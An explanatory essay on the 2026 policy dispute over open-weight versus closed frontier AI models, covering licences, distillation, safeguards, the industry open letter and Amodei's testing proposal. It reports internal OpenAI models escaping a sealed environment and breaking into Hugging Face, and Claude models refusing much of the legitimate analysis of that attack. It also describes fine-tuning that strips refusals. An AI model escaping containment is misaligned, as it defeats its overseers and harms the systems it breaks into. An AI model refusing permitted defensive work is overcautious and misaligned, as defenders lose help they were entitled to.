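# Open and Closed Frontier AI Models: The Policy Dispute and the Tension with Privacy

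## What it means for a model to be open or closed

A large language model is a computer program that answers requests with text or code, and its abilities depend on a very large set of numbers called weights. Anthropic's models are closed, meaning that the company keeps the weights on servers it controls and sells access to the models. The Chinese companies Moonshot AI and DeepSeek release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download from the internet. The most capable models at any date, known as the frontier, have mostly been closed, but during 2026 open-weight models came close enough to the frontier that officials in Washington discussed restricting them.

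People who favour open release point to competition, research and users' control over their own data. People who oppose it for the most capable models point to misuse, since a developer cannot recall a model's weights once others have copied them. Privacy concerns support both sides. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own machines does not have to send patient records to anyone else. But the model's weights may contain fragments of personal information from its training text, and nobody can delete those fragments from every copy.

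Two laws govern much of this in Europe. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, sets the conditions under which organisations may use personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems by risk. It also places separate duties on companies that supply general-purpose models, and extra duties on those that supply the most capable ones.

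### What a person who downloads the weights can do

To produce a reply, software splits the request into short pieces of text called tokens, turns each one into a list of numbers, and passes those lists through many layers of multiplication and addition. The weights are the numbers used in the multiplication. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

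Training sets the values of a model's weights. The developer has the model predict the next token throughout an enormous body of text and, after each batch of predictions, adjusts every weight slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. A shorter round of training then teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse some requests. The weights store the results of both stages. Moonshot released the 2.8 trillion weights of its Kimi K3 model as a 1.56-terabyte download (Willison, 2026). Anyone who has that file and a fairly short program to do the arithmetic has a working copy of the model.

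A closed model runs on its developer's servers. Users type into an app, or their software sends text through a programming interface (an API), and the servers send text back. This is convenient and spares customers a great deal of expensive hardware, but the developer controls the price, which version is available and who may use it. Sometimes a government has control too. In June 2026 an export-control order from the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take its two most advanced models offline. The order would not have disabled a copy on a customer's own disk. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) treats the episode as a preview of how access to closed models could become a bargaining chip.

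A person who downloads the weights can do four things that the API customer can't, or can do only as far as the developer permits:

1. Run the model privately, so that prompts and documents never leave the building.
2. Inspect it. Some research into why models behave as they do requires direct access to the weights, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out; answers from an API are not enough.
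3. Fine-tune it, which means training the finished model further on new data to change how it behaves. A law firm might use its own contracts. Some closed developers sell fine-tuning as a service, but the altered weights stay with them.
4. Pass it on, altered or not, as far as the licence allows.

In practice the first item depends on money. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3*, recommends running the model on a cluster of 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models. Few hospitals own such a cluster. Most people who use a model of that size will rent it from a hosting company, which will then receive their prompts. They have more hosts to choose from than a closed model's customers do, which has some value, but their data still leaves their own systems. Smaller models come much closer to letting users keep their data in-house. Meta advertises its Muse Spark Open, which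 has 816 billion weights but only 42 billion active at a time, as able to run on Apple desktop computers.

Downloading a model also changes which safeguards against misuse apply. A closed developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, filter inputs and outputs, monitor accounts for patterns of abuse, and ban users. Only the trained refusals are in the weights. The other safeguards run on the developer's servers, so they don't come with the download. Fine-tuning can remove the refusals, and Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets weakened them by accident. If the developer later finds a flaw, it can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it.

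Distillation also matters a great deal to the politics. It means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", which gives the student much of the teacher's behaviour for far less than the teacher cost. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Distillation requires a large number of the teacher's answers but not its weights, and anyone with enough API accounts can collect those answers. Keeping a model closed therefore protects its weights, barring theft, but only partly protects its abilities.

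### The degrees of release

"Open" and "closed" are the ends of a scale, and a model can stop at several points along it.

At the closed end, a developer lets only its own staff use a model. Such models can still affect outsiders, who seldom learn much about them and sometimes hear of them because something has gone wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing internally had escaped from a sealed environment and broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open weights. One of them was an unreleased successor to GPT-5.6 Sol, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*.

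The next step is access through an app or an API. Anthropic's Claude Fable models are released this way, as are most of the best-known commercial systems. In a narrower version, the developer opens the API only to partners it has picked.

The next step towards openness is to release the weights under a licence that limits what people may do with them. Kimi K3 is the clearest current example. Its licence, published with the weights as Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, grants very broad rights to use, alter and sell the model, but sets two conditions. A company that sells outsiders access to language models, and whose group has revenue of more than $20 million over any twelve months, must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Very large consumer products must display the model's name. Purely internal use is exempt from both conditions.

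The threshold counts the whole group's revenue, whatever share of it comes from K3. *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), a survey of the new licences by the Chinese business outlet Huxiu, explains that a start-up earning $19 million a year entirely from selling model access owes nothing, while a large cloud company could cross the threshold on the first day it hosts K3. Moonshot is clearly targeting the big hosting platforms, which can make money from weights that someone else paid to train.

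Some weights are released under a permissive licence, such as the MIT licence, a short software licence that lets people do almost anything as long as they keep the copyright notice. DeepSeek V4-Pro is released this way. Huxiu notes that DeepSeek has kept the licence while raising its peak-hour API prices by 350 per cent, betting that it can run the model more cheaply than its imitators. A developer may release different models on different terms. Alibaba released the small Qwen3.8-27B under a permissive licence but put restrictions on its flagship, Qwen3.8-Max.

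The difference between these two kinds of licence matters little to arguments about misuse. A criminal can do anything with the K3 weights that he could do with the DeepSeek weights, and will ignore the terms of either licence. The licence matters to companies that expect to be sued if they break the terms, and to regulators whose rules depend on it.

Developers of the most open models publish the weights, the training code, and either the training data or a full account of it. Olmo, from the American research institute Ai2, is the standard example.

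A developer can open a closed model at any time, but as Tse and colleagues stress, it can't close a model once the weights have been released.

### Why most "open" models are only open-weight

Newspapers and companies often call any downloadable model "open source", but the Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the accepted definition of open-source software, objects to that usage. Its test comes from software and requires four freedoms: to use, study, modify and share the work without asking the owner's permission. Software meets the test if its developer publishes the source code under a licence that grants those freedoms. But a model has three main components (training data, weights, and the code that prepared the data and ran the training), and a developer can publish any one of them without the others.

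The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) argues that weights alone deliver only some of the freedoms of open source, and those only in part. They fall shortest on the freedom to study a model. If a model gives a strange answer, the weights offer some clues, but the explanation may lie in the training data, which outsiders cannot inspect. Olmo's training data is available to outsiders. Researchers inserted new information into it and tracked the stages at which the model memorised and forgot that information, an experiment that needed the full dataset and copies of the model saved part-way through training. James Landay of Stanford HAI calls the release of weights alone "open distribution".

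Very few capable models pass this test. Kimi K3 fails on two counts, because it comes without its training data and a large hosting company must ask permission to use it. A model with an MIT licence but no published data or training code fails only on the first.

The definition makes an exception for training data, allowing a developer to publish a detailed description of how it built the dataset instead of the dataset itself. This exception matters for privacy because training data for large models usually includes material scraped from the web, and a developer that published all of it would also publish whatever personal information it had scraped. Complete openness about a model therefore conflicts with the privacy of the people in its training data, regardless of what the weights have stored.

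There is no single agreed definition of "open source" for AI models. The Linux Foundation, an industry body that looks after many shared software projects, has a rival scheme that grades releases by what they include, and Stanford HAI endorses its top grade. These bodies disagree about how much a release must include to qualify as open source, but they agree that weights alone are not enough.

### From GPT-2 to Kimi K3

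The first well-known argument over releasing weights concerned GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights, and Kimi K3 has nearly two thousand times as many. OpenAI at first published only a much smaller version, saying that people might use the full one to mass-produce deceptive text. It released larger versions in stages and the complete model that November, by which time it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

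In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its Llama model only to researchers who applied for them, but within about two weeks somebody had posted the files publicly. Meta released later versions for commercial use and became the leading Western developer of open-weight models. In January 2025 DeepSeek published R1, a model trained to reason step by step, under the MIT licence. The research group Epoch AI, whose work on the subject is collected in *Open-weight models*, described R1 as a rival to OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2.

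Meta meanwhile moved toward closed models. On 8 April 2026 it announced Muse Spark, which it offered in its own products and to selected partners through a private API preview. Fortune (2026) observed that this made Muse Spark more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals. In *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta said it hoped to open-source later versions. About six months later, on 15 October, it published the weights of Muse Spark Open (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026).

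Open-weight models became a national political issue in the United States over twelve days in July 2026. On 16 July, Moonshot launched Kimi K3 through its app and API and promised to release the weights by 27 July. Moonshot conceded that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, but its performance was close to theirs and it was cheap. Four days after the launch, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that parts of the administration wanted to restrict Chinese open models and that officials had considered and dropped several such plans the year before.

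On 22 July the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable on an industrial scale. A Moonshot executive had denied such claims a day earlier. Kratsios also defended ordinary distillation and open models. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) suggested that this distinction could let the government act against Chinese companies without restricting open weights in general. On 23 July British and American government testers reported that K3 was well below other frontier models in cyberattack and defence.

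The industry had begun to split by then. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. On 24 July Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI runs on, published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter with 24 other companies and organisations, including Microsoft and Meta, that urged Washington to avoid "premature restrictions". The split stopped following business models that weekend, when OpenAI and Google, which both sell closed models, also signed the letter. Anthropic was then the only frontier lab that had not signed. On 27 July Moonshot put the K3 weights on Hugging Face. The same day, Anthropic published a reply in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied ever having sought a ban and asked for mandatory safety testing of the most capable models, open and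 closed.

More than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August. Officials had discussed restrictions including sanctions and a ban on American cloud companies dealing with the Chinese developers, but the administration set these aside for the time being after the outcry, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, citing the New York Times. A federal framework for checking frontier models before release followed in August. The White House did not plan to publish the text, but Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that, under its terms, no part of it may be interpreted as restricting open models already released. By early November, Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3.

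## The case for open release

The July 2026 industry letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* is the best-known statement of the case for open models, and it contains most of the arguments other supporters make. Willison (2026) says in *Open letters about AI development* that Microsoft organised the letter, and reads it as an attempt to prevent a ban or limits on open weights.

The signatories begin with open-source software, which now supports most of the internet, and want AI to develop the same way. They think the United States should measure its lead more by how far AI spreads into factories, hospitals and classrooms than by whether it has the single best model. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", including the difficulty of tracing modified versions, but they think prohibition is the wrong response. They ask the federal government for more computing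 power for start-ups and researchers, and for investment in shared datasets and testing tools. They also defend distillation as ordinary practice and say targeted laws should deal with unlawful copying of closed models. Huxiu's *通篇不提中国AI的公开信* (2026) complains that they never say where lawful distillation ends.

### Who signed, and what they stand to gain

The version that Nvidia published on 24 July lists 25 names. Besides Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, they include IBM, Dell, Palantir, the model developers Mistral and Reflection, the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, and two nonprofits, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Apple and Anthropic are not on the list.

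The list of signatories then grew so fast that press reports disagree about its length. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), datelined the same day, counted 32, including OpenAI. Two days later ifeng's *谷歌、AMD、Cloudflare等公司加入，签署支持AI开源模型发展公开信组织增至50家* (2026) counted 50, with Google and the chipmaker AMD newly added. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, did not sign at first but had done so by 2 August. On 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, including Nvidia, but Anthropic and Apple still had not signed.

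Many of the signatories make money when other people's models are free. Nvidia sells chips and, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), benefits from every additional model that creates demand for them. 吕 (2026), in *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？*, adds that Microsoft rents out computing through Azure and doesn't want to depend on OpenAI alone. Venture investors need open models because few start-ups could afford to train a large one. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator in effect signed twice, since the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group they set up in 2025, is also among the original 25 signatories.

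Nvidia's interest is narrower than openness in general. Its *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of its annual report, warned investors that open-source AI could reduce demand for its products if developers ran it on competitors' platforms. Anthropic, the holdout, has interests too. The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights* (2026) quotes the venture capitalist Bill Gurley, who attributed the company's reluctance to its "corporate economic strategy". The length of the list is therefore weak evidence for any of the arguments, but people can profit from an argument that is also correct, so each one needs checking.

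### Competition and price

The seller of a closed model charges enough to cover its hardware plus a margin, which has to pay for training. If the weights are open, any company with enough accelerators can sell the same model. A host that charges much more than its running costs will lose customers to another host whose copy gives the same quality of answer, so the price falls towards the cost of computing. The economists Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue, whose study is the subject of Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?*, liken the result to a commodity market. They found that closed models cost about six times as much on average in 2025. (Nagle is also chief economist of the Linux Foundation, which signed the letter.)

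Cheap alternatives should also restrain closed sellers' prices, but the evidence is mixed. In mid-2025 closed models still handled nearly 80 per cent of the text that passed through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models through one interface. *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter's records, found that models priced 10 per cent lower had only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use. It concludes that closed sellers keep their pricing power for the most important work. But it compares different models, and the expensive ones are usually better, so it can't show how many customers a closed seller would lose by raising its price. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites other research in which the shares of open and closed models did change with their relative price and capabilities.

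Customers have also moved towards open models since then. The investor Tunguz later put open-weight models at 69 per cent of OpenRouter's volume. Developers choose OpenRouter because they like to switch between models, so other businesses are probably moving more slowly. Nagle points out that leaving a closed model is expensive for a company that has built its software around it. Some large firms are leaving anyway. American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate* reports that open models now handle about a quarter of AT&T's AI use, and that the company expects the share to reach 80 per cent in time. But *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) finds that the pressure from open models falls mainly on the model itself, and less on the services that companies sell around it.

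The mechanism needs many hosts, and a licence like Kimi K3's reduces their number by making large hosting companies negotiate with Moonshot first. It also needs someone to fund training. Price competition among hosts removes the margin that would have done so, and Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, reports that some open-weight labs struggle to raise capital because their weights are free. Hedlin wants the American government to promise tens of billions of dollars to labs whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety. If open frontier models need that much public money, their price understates their full cost, a problem the letter's signatories say little about.

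### Research and audit

A researcher with API access can send a model questions and read the answers, while one with the weights can also record the numbers inside the network as it runs, change some of them, and see how the output changes. Other researchers can repeat the experiment on the identical model, which is impossible with an API once the company has retired that version. Tse and colleagues add that testers can attack an open model with the same tools a criminal would use, including fine-tuning. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out, poorer institutions can build on them only if somebody releases them.

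Scientists who only want to use AI have a weaker version of this argument. *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (2026) calls open weights obviously desirable for academics, who could host them cheaply and keep their data in-house. But it finds them less useful than frontier models for theoretical physics, and warns that physicists would be at a disadvantage if their institutions made them rely on open models alone.

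James Landay of Stanford HAI broadly agrees with the letter but thinks it doesn't go far enough. He argues that without the training data, nobody can study how that data shaped a model's cultural assumptions or properly audit how fairly it represents different populations. Landay wants universities to build leading models themselves, because they can work on longer timelines than companies and publish their work for others to check. At current costs, few universities could do this without substantial outside funding.

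He also observes that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, came out of published research that other labs could study. That's true, but it is an argument for publishing methods rather than weights. A lab can describe its methods in full and keep the weights private, or release the weights and explain almost nothing.

The letter's signatories also argue that openness improves security, because when many people can examine a model, they find more of its flaws, as happened with open-source software. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) makes the same point and adds that only a closed developer's own staff can examine the inner workings of its models. Huxiu objects to the analogy because a programmer can read source code line by line, but nobody can read a model's billions of numbers that way. The safety claim therefore rests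 on people being able to test the model rather than see how it works. Testing is valuable, and the weights allow more of it than an API does, but it gives much less assurance than reading the code.

Finding a flaw in an open model doesn't fix the copies already in use, because nobody can make users install a corrected version. Alibaba's Qwen models have more than 113,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, according to the American Action Forum. A flaw in a Qwen base model is probably present in thousands of them, and each maintainer would have to repeat the fine-tuning on a corrected base, which many won't do. The problem is milder in software, where a patch usually changes a few lines and leaves the user's own work alone.

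### A model that no supplier can change or withdraw

A company that builds a product on an API needs its supplier to keep offering the same model version at an affordable price. Landay calls a closed model behind an API "the ultimate walled garden" because the longer customers stay, the more of their history the supplier holds and the harder it is to leave. Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June 2026 showed that a supplier may have no choice about whether to keep a model available. A day later, the Chinese developer Z.ai launched its open-weight GLM-5.2 and, according to The Next Web, cited the withdrawal as evidence that customers can't rely on American models.

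Brookings adds that a vehicle or rescue drone can't always wait for a reply from a distant server, and that a model on board keeps working when the connection fails. This is an argument for small open models, because nothing near the frontier would fit in a drone. Brookings also expects open weights to lead to more harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and directs its work (Claude Code is one). This is less convincing, since independent developers can also build harnesses on closed models' APIs.

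Stability is probably the soundest argument for open release, because it follows directly from having a copy of the model. But the copy doesn't improve, and nothing obliges the developer to release the next model. OpenAI kept its weights closed for years after GPT-2, and Meta kept Muse Spark closed for six months. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) treats openness as a choice that a developer makes separately for each generation, and that lowers other companies' costs of adapting the model. Free weights can win users for a family of models, and the developer can start charging for access once those users have built on it. The users keep the old model, which falls further behind the frontier every month. A business that will need a frontier model next year therefore depends on a developer's strategy, whether it uses open models or closed ones.

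### National independence

Governments have the same worry on a larger scale. A ministry that uses an American API depends on an American company and on the officials who regulate it. If the ministry runs downloaded weights on domestic servers, no foreign government can switch the model off. The ministry can also fine-tune the model for a language that commercial developers neglect.

The letter presents this as a matter of American sovereignty. But Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* that Xi Jinping had claimed openness for China a week earlier, calling in Shanghai for "a symphony of global cooperation". Most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese when Hedlin wrote in September, so a country that wanted independence from American suppliers would usually have ended up with a Chinese model.

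Brookings and Hedlin conclude that the United States should build better open models. Brookings compares a ban on Chinese models to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it blames for higher prices and less choice at home while Chinese manufacturers took markets elsewhere. Hedlin is more concerned with safety, and argues that the United States, with an estimated 75 per cent of the world's computing capacity and a strong safety research community, is well placed to develop ways of removing dangerous abilities from open models. It could then share these methods, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. Hedlin also thinks that two countries with frontier open models would find it easier to agree on safety standards, since each would be giving up something comparable. These arguments assume that the safer models work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global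 AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international research agenda, reports that the best methods for removing dangerous knowledge from a finished model withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. Filtering the training data works better, at least for biology.

Even a safe open model only lets a country use AI independently, but whoever trained the model decides whether there will be another. Landay says that if "open" just means downloadable, the result is the "same concentration of power, different flag".

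### Capable tools for defenders

The standard example for the defenders' argument comes from July 2026, after OpenAI's escaped models broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face staff first asked Claude Opus and Fable to help analyse the attack, but both refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analysing an exploit the same as launching one. The staff then used GLM-5.2 to review more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions, which let the company keep its sensitive data on its own infrastructure. On 27 July, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of 37 members, and used the incident to make the case for it.

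Supporters of open release argue that attackers will get capable AI anyway, so refusals mostly hinder people who follow the rules. A defender who holds the weights can remove the refusals and adapt the model to the job. The incident also supports the letter's claim that closed models aren't safe by default, since the models that broke in were closed.

But Hugging Face's problem was the refusals, and a closed developer can relax those for defenders it trusts. Anthropic's Project Glasswing already gives vetted organisations early access to its models to find and fix security flaws, without releasing the weights. Vetting takes time, though, and a small company in the middle of a break-in may not have applied. The case for open weights is strongest for such defenders. Attackers can also download the same unrestricted model, and one successful investigation isn't enough evidence to tell whether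 attackers or defenders gain more.

### Diffusion of power

Many supporters also think it is dangerous for a few companies to control a technology this important. Landay worries that these companies decide who gets access, at what price, and whose values go into a tool that increasingly affects how people think. Brookings fears regulatory capture, in which the dominant firms shape the rules to keep newcomers out. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, endorsed the letter, arguing that open source prevents power from becoming centralised. If a company or a government denies a newspaper or an opposition party access to a closed model, it can run an open one instead.

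Open weights spread the use of AI much further than they spread control over it. A handful of companies will still train the leading models, and a company with a hundred thousand accelerators can run vastly more copies of Kimi K3 than a university with the recommended 64. The number of copies matters a great deal when AI systems do much of the work. Open weights leave the university better off than it would be without them, but they also help people whom nobody would want to have more power.

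### Which models the arguments cover

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus* recognises that some models might enable serious misuse if released openly, even with safeguards, while keeping others closed would hold back science or concentrate power. Most arguments for openness don't apply to both kinds of model, though supporters often talk as if they did.

Competition, stability and local adaptation are good reasons to release a model that has no dangerous abilities, and much research is also possible on such models. A hospital that summarises patient records loses nothing if its model can't help design a pathogen. Someone could accept all these arguments and still oppose the release of a model that could help design one. The letter even advises organisations to keep frontier capability for "genuine frontier problems" and use efficient, specialised models for the rest, which supports having a good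 supply of ordinary open models.

The arguments from defence and from power do extend to dangerous models. The signatories say defenders need "comparable capabilities" to attackers, so they would have little use for a model with its hacking skills removed. If the most capable models confer the most power, releasing only lesser ones leaves that power with those who already hold it. Safety researchers studying how a dangerous ability works also need a model that has it.

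The strength of these two arguments depends on the danger. In cybersecurity, a defender who finds a hole can often patch it within days, and the skill needed to find it is so close to ordinary programming that a developer would struggle to remove one from a model and keep the other. In biology, by contrast, giving everyone a model that can help design a pathogen doesn't give them a vaccine against it. The argument from power is a reason to limit what a few firms can do with their models, but publishing the weights is only one way to do that, and outside oversight is another.

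The letter does not distinguish between safe and dangerous models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote in support of it that the world needs "frontier open models" as well as closed ones. The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". That standard is sensible for a product that its maker can recall, but by the time anyone has demonstrated a harm from an open-weight model, other people have already downloaded it and the developer cannot recall it.

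## The case for withholding the most capable models

People who want to withhold the most capable models build their case on the fact that nobody can recall published weights. The argument has four steps:

1. Some abilities let a few people do enormous harm.
2. A developer that keeps a model closed can monitor how people use it, ban those who abuse it, patch its flaws and, if all else fails, take it offline.
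3. Publishing the weights gives up all four powers, over every copy, for good.
4. So a developer that publishes a dangerous model by mistake can't correct the mistake.

Anyone who accepts all four has a reason to hold a model back until its developer is very confident that it is safe. The argument doesn't apply to models that nobody could do much harm with.

### How a model could help a few people do great harm

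Amodei argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that a good enough model could give anyone who wants to kill on a large scale the skill to do it. Such killing takes both the wish and the skill, which he thinks rarely occur together. Someone able to make and release a plague has probably spent years earning a doctorate and has a career to lose. The cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people with sarin gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995 but lacked the ability to use a contagious agent. A model could supply that skill by guiding someone through weeks or months of work and helping when a step went wrong, much as technical support does.

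Amodei worries less about cyberattacks than about biological attacks. Cyberattacks are less likely to kill, and defenders have some hope of keeping up. In biology the attacker has the advantage, because a virus spreads by itself while governments have to organise detection, vaccines and treatment for huge numbers of people.

Amodei also raises what he considers the best objection to his argument, that people who could use a model this way may not do so. A project lasting months needs patience that most violent loners don't have, and a plague may infect the person who releases it. He would bet that an attack won't happen as soon as it becomes possible. But he calls this a flimsy protection, because it has to fail only once across millions of people and several years.

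How much today's models help attackers is disputed, but at least one developer now treats the danger in cybersecurity as current. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" level in the company's safety framework. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that staff at both companies feared some of these models were too dangerous ever to release. If they are right, even offering access to those models through an API would be a mistake, and publishing the weights would be much worse.

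### What a developer gives up by publishing

Amodei concedes that people can "jailbreak" any model, meaning that they can get it to answer requests it was trained to refuse. Since mid-2025 Anthropic has therefore also run a classifier that detects and blocks output related to biological weapons. The classifier accounts for close to 5 per cent of the cost of running some of the company's models. When somebody finds a way around it, Anthropic can update it for every customer at once. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a similar combination of blocking and monitoring. Models can also be withdrawn. The export-control order of June 2026 kept Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

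A developer cannot do any of this to a downloaded copy. Hosting companies could do some of it by monitoring their customers and banning those who abuse the model. But banned customers can go to another host, or rent bare hardware and load the weights themselves.

A published model can also become more dangerous after release, because people will keep finding better ways to prompt it, fine-tune it and connect it to new tools for years. The developer has to guess what the model will be able to do after these improvements, and tests before release can only partly inform that guess.

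The risk of a grave mistake also grows with the number of releases. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each release of a frontier model's weights has an independent 1 per cent chance of being a grave mistake. After 50 releases, the chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40 per cent. Closed releases go wrong too, but their developers have a chance to stop the harm.

By contrast, a developer that withholds a model and later finds it harmless can publish it the next day, having lost some months of benefits. This asymmetry is a good reason for caution, but waiting helps only if somebody learns something or prepares a defence in the meantime, and most of its value disappears once another developer publishes an equally capable model. Some harms of waiting are also hard to undo. If a few firms use the time to entrench themselves, publishing the weights later may not dislodge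 them.

### Amodei's post of 27 July 2026

Amodei applied these ideas to the dispute over Kimi K3 in the post Anthropic published on 27 July. He wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", because they cost nothing beyond the computing to run them and are useful to businesses, developers and researchers.

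Amodei then described two "nightmare scenarios". In the one that worries him most, an authoritarian government builds more powerful AI than the United States has and uses it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He considers the Chinese Communist Party the most capable threat. Whether a model's weights are open does not matter in this scenario, and Amodei suggests the most dangerous model might be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to China's army and security ministry.

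His secondary fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning they pursue aims their developers didn't intend. Open weights do matter here, for the reasons already given. But he argues that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would achieve nothing, since legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the attackers. He acknowledges that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition and says that protecting them was never his goal.

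Amodei proposed three measures instead:

- The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling.
- It should deter industrial-scale distillation, which he says can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones despite China's shortage of chips.
- All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should go through mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

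Only the testing requirement deals directly with release. Amodei wrote that tests, rather than a decision in advance, should determine whether open models carry extra risk. He also described modular training, which Anthropic and the company AE Studio have researched, as a promising way to make open models safer. He thinks testing would have to be global to be effective, and that even China might agree to it because preventing biological attacks is in its interest too.

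He agreed with the industry letter that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses, but he rejected its safety claims. He thought it at least as likely that open weights would make safeguards harder to develop, and that broad access would help attackers more than defenders. He again used the example of biology, where defence could take years even if it went as well as Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid vaccines.

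Amodei's denial is accurate, but his testing rule could come close to a ban on open models at the frontier. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, his June 2026 essay, had proposed that outside testers examine every model above a threshold of computing power, and that the government be able to block or reverse the release of any that fails. No government can reverse the release of weights, so an open model would have to satisfy the testers before publication. It would also have to pass without the filters that a closed model's developer can run on its own servers. Unless somebody develops safeguards that survive fine-tuning, the same rule would stop many more open releases than closed ones. That may be the right outcome if the dangers are as great as Amodei fears, but he doesn't state this consequence in the post.

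### Where OpenAI differs

Before the industry letter appeared, an OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that Chinese advances "are not an argument against openness" but show the need for a national framework to evaluate new models quickly and manage their risks. OpenAI did not explain how openness would fit into that framework. It signed the letter soon afterwards, endorsing the safety claims that Amodei rejects.

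In a later policy statement, OpenAI wrote that frontier safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name". The company wants safety requirements to apply only to the few well-funded laboratories with the most capable systems, and says open models can help, particularly in cybersecurity.

OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about how much power testers should have. They published federal proposals eight days apart in June 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out that OpenAI's evaluator could not block a release, while Anthropic's proposal would let the government block one. The companies also backed different versions of a Massachusetts bill. Anthropic's version required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and let the state's attorney general seek penalties, and OpenAI's had neither provision.

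OpenAI and Anthropic both withhold the weights of their best models. OpenAI has released the weights of some less capable models, such as gpt-oss, and Anthropic has released none. OpenAI treats withholding mostly as a company's own decision, while Anthropic would let the government require it.

### Masnick's charge that the conditions amount to a ban

Masnick (2026) replied to Amodei's post two days later on the blog Techdirt, in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*. He accuses Amodei of opposing a ban on open models while asking for a ban on the conditions that make good ones possible. He mainly objects to the crackdown on distillation. If tests catch dangerous abilities however a model acquired them, he argues, the crackdown adds nothing to safety and only protects American companies from cheaper rivals.

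This leaves out Amodei's stated purpose, which is mainly to slow a rival state, and the limits of testing. American rules can't make a company in Beijing submit its model for testing before publishing it, but anything that slows the company also delays the day it might publish a dangerous model. Amodei makes this point about chips, and it applies equally to distillation.

The strength of Masnick's charge also depends on how much open models rely on distillation. He doubts that Moonshot could have distilled Fable 5 in the short time the model was available. If he is right, a crackdown would have had little effect on Kimi K3, but otherwise Moonshot depends on work that Anthropic paid for. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (Artzi, 2026) describes open models in that case as "hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp". A better objection from advocates of open models is that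 a law treating distillation as theft could also restrict models that their makers developed independently.

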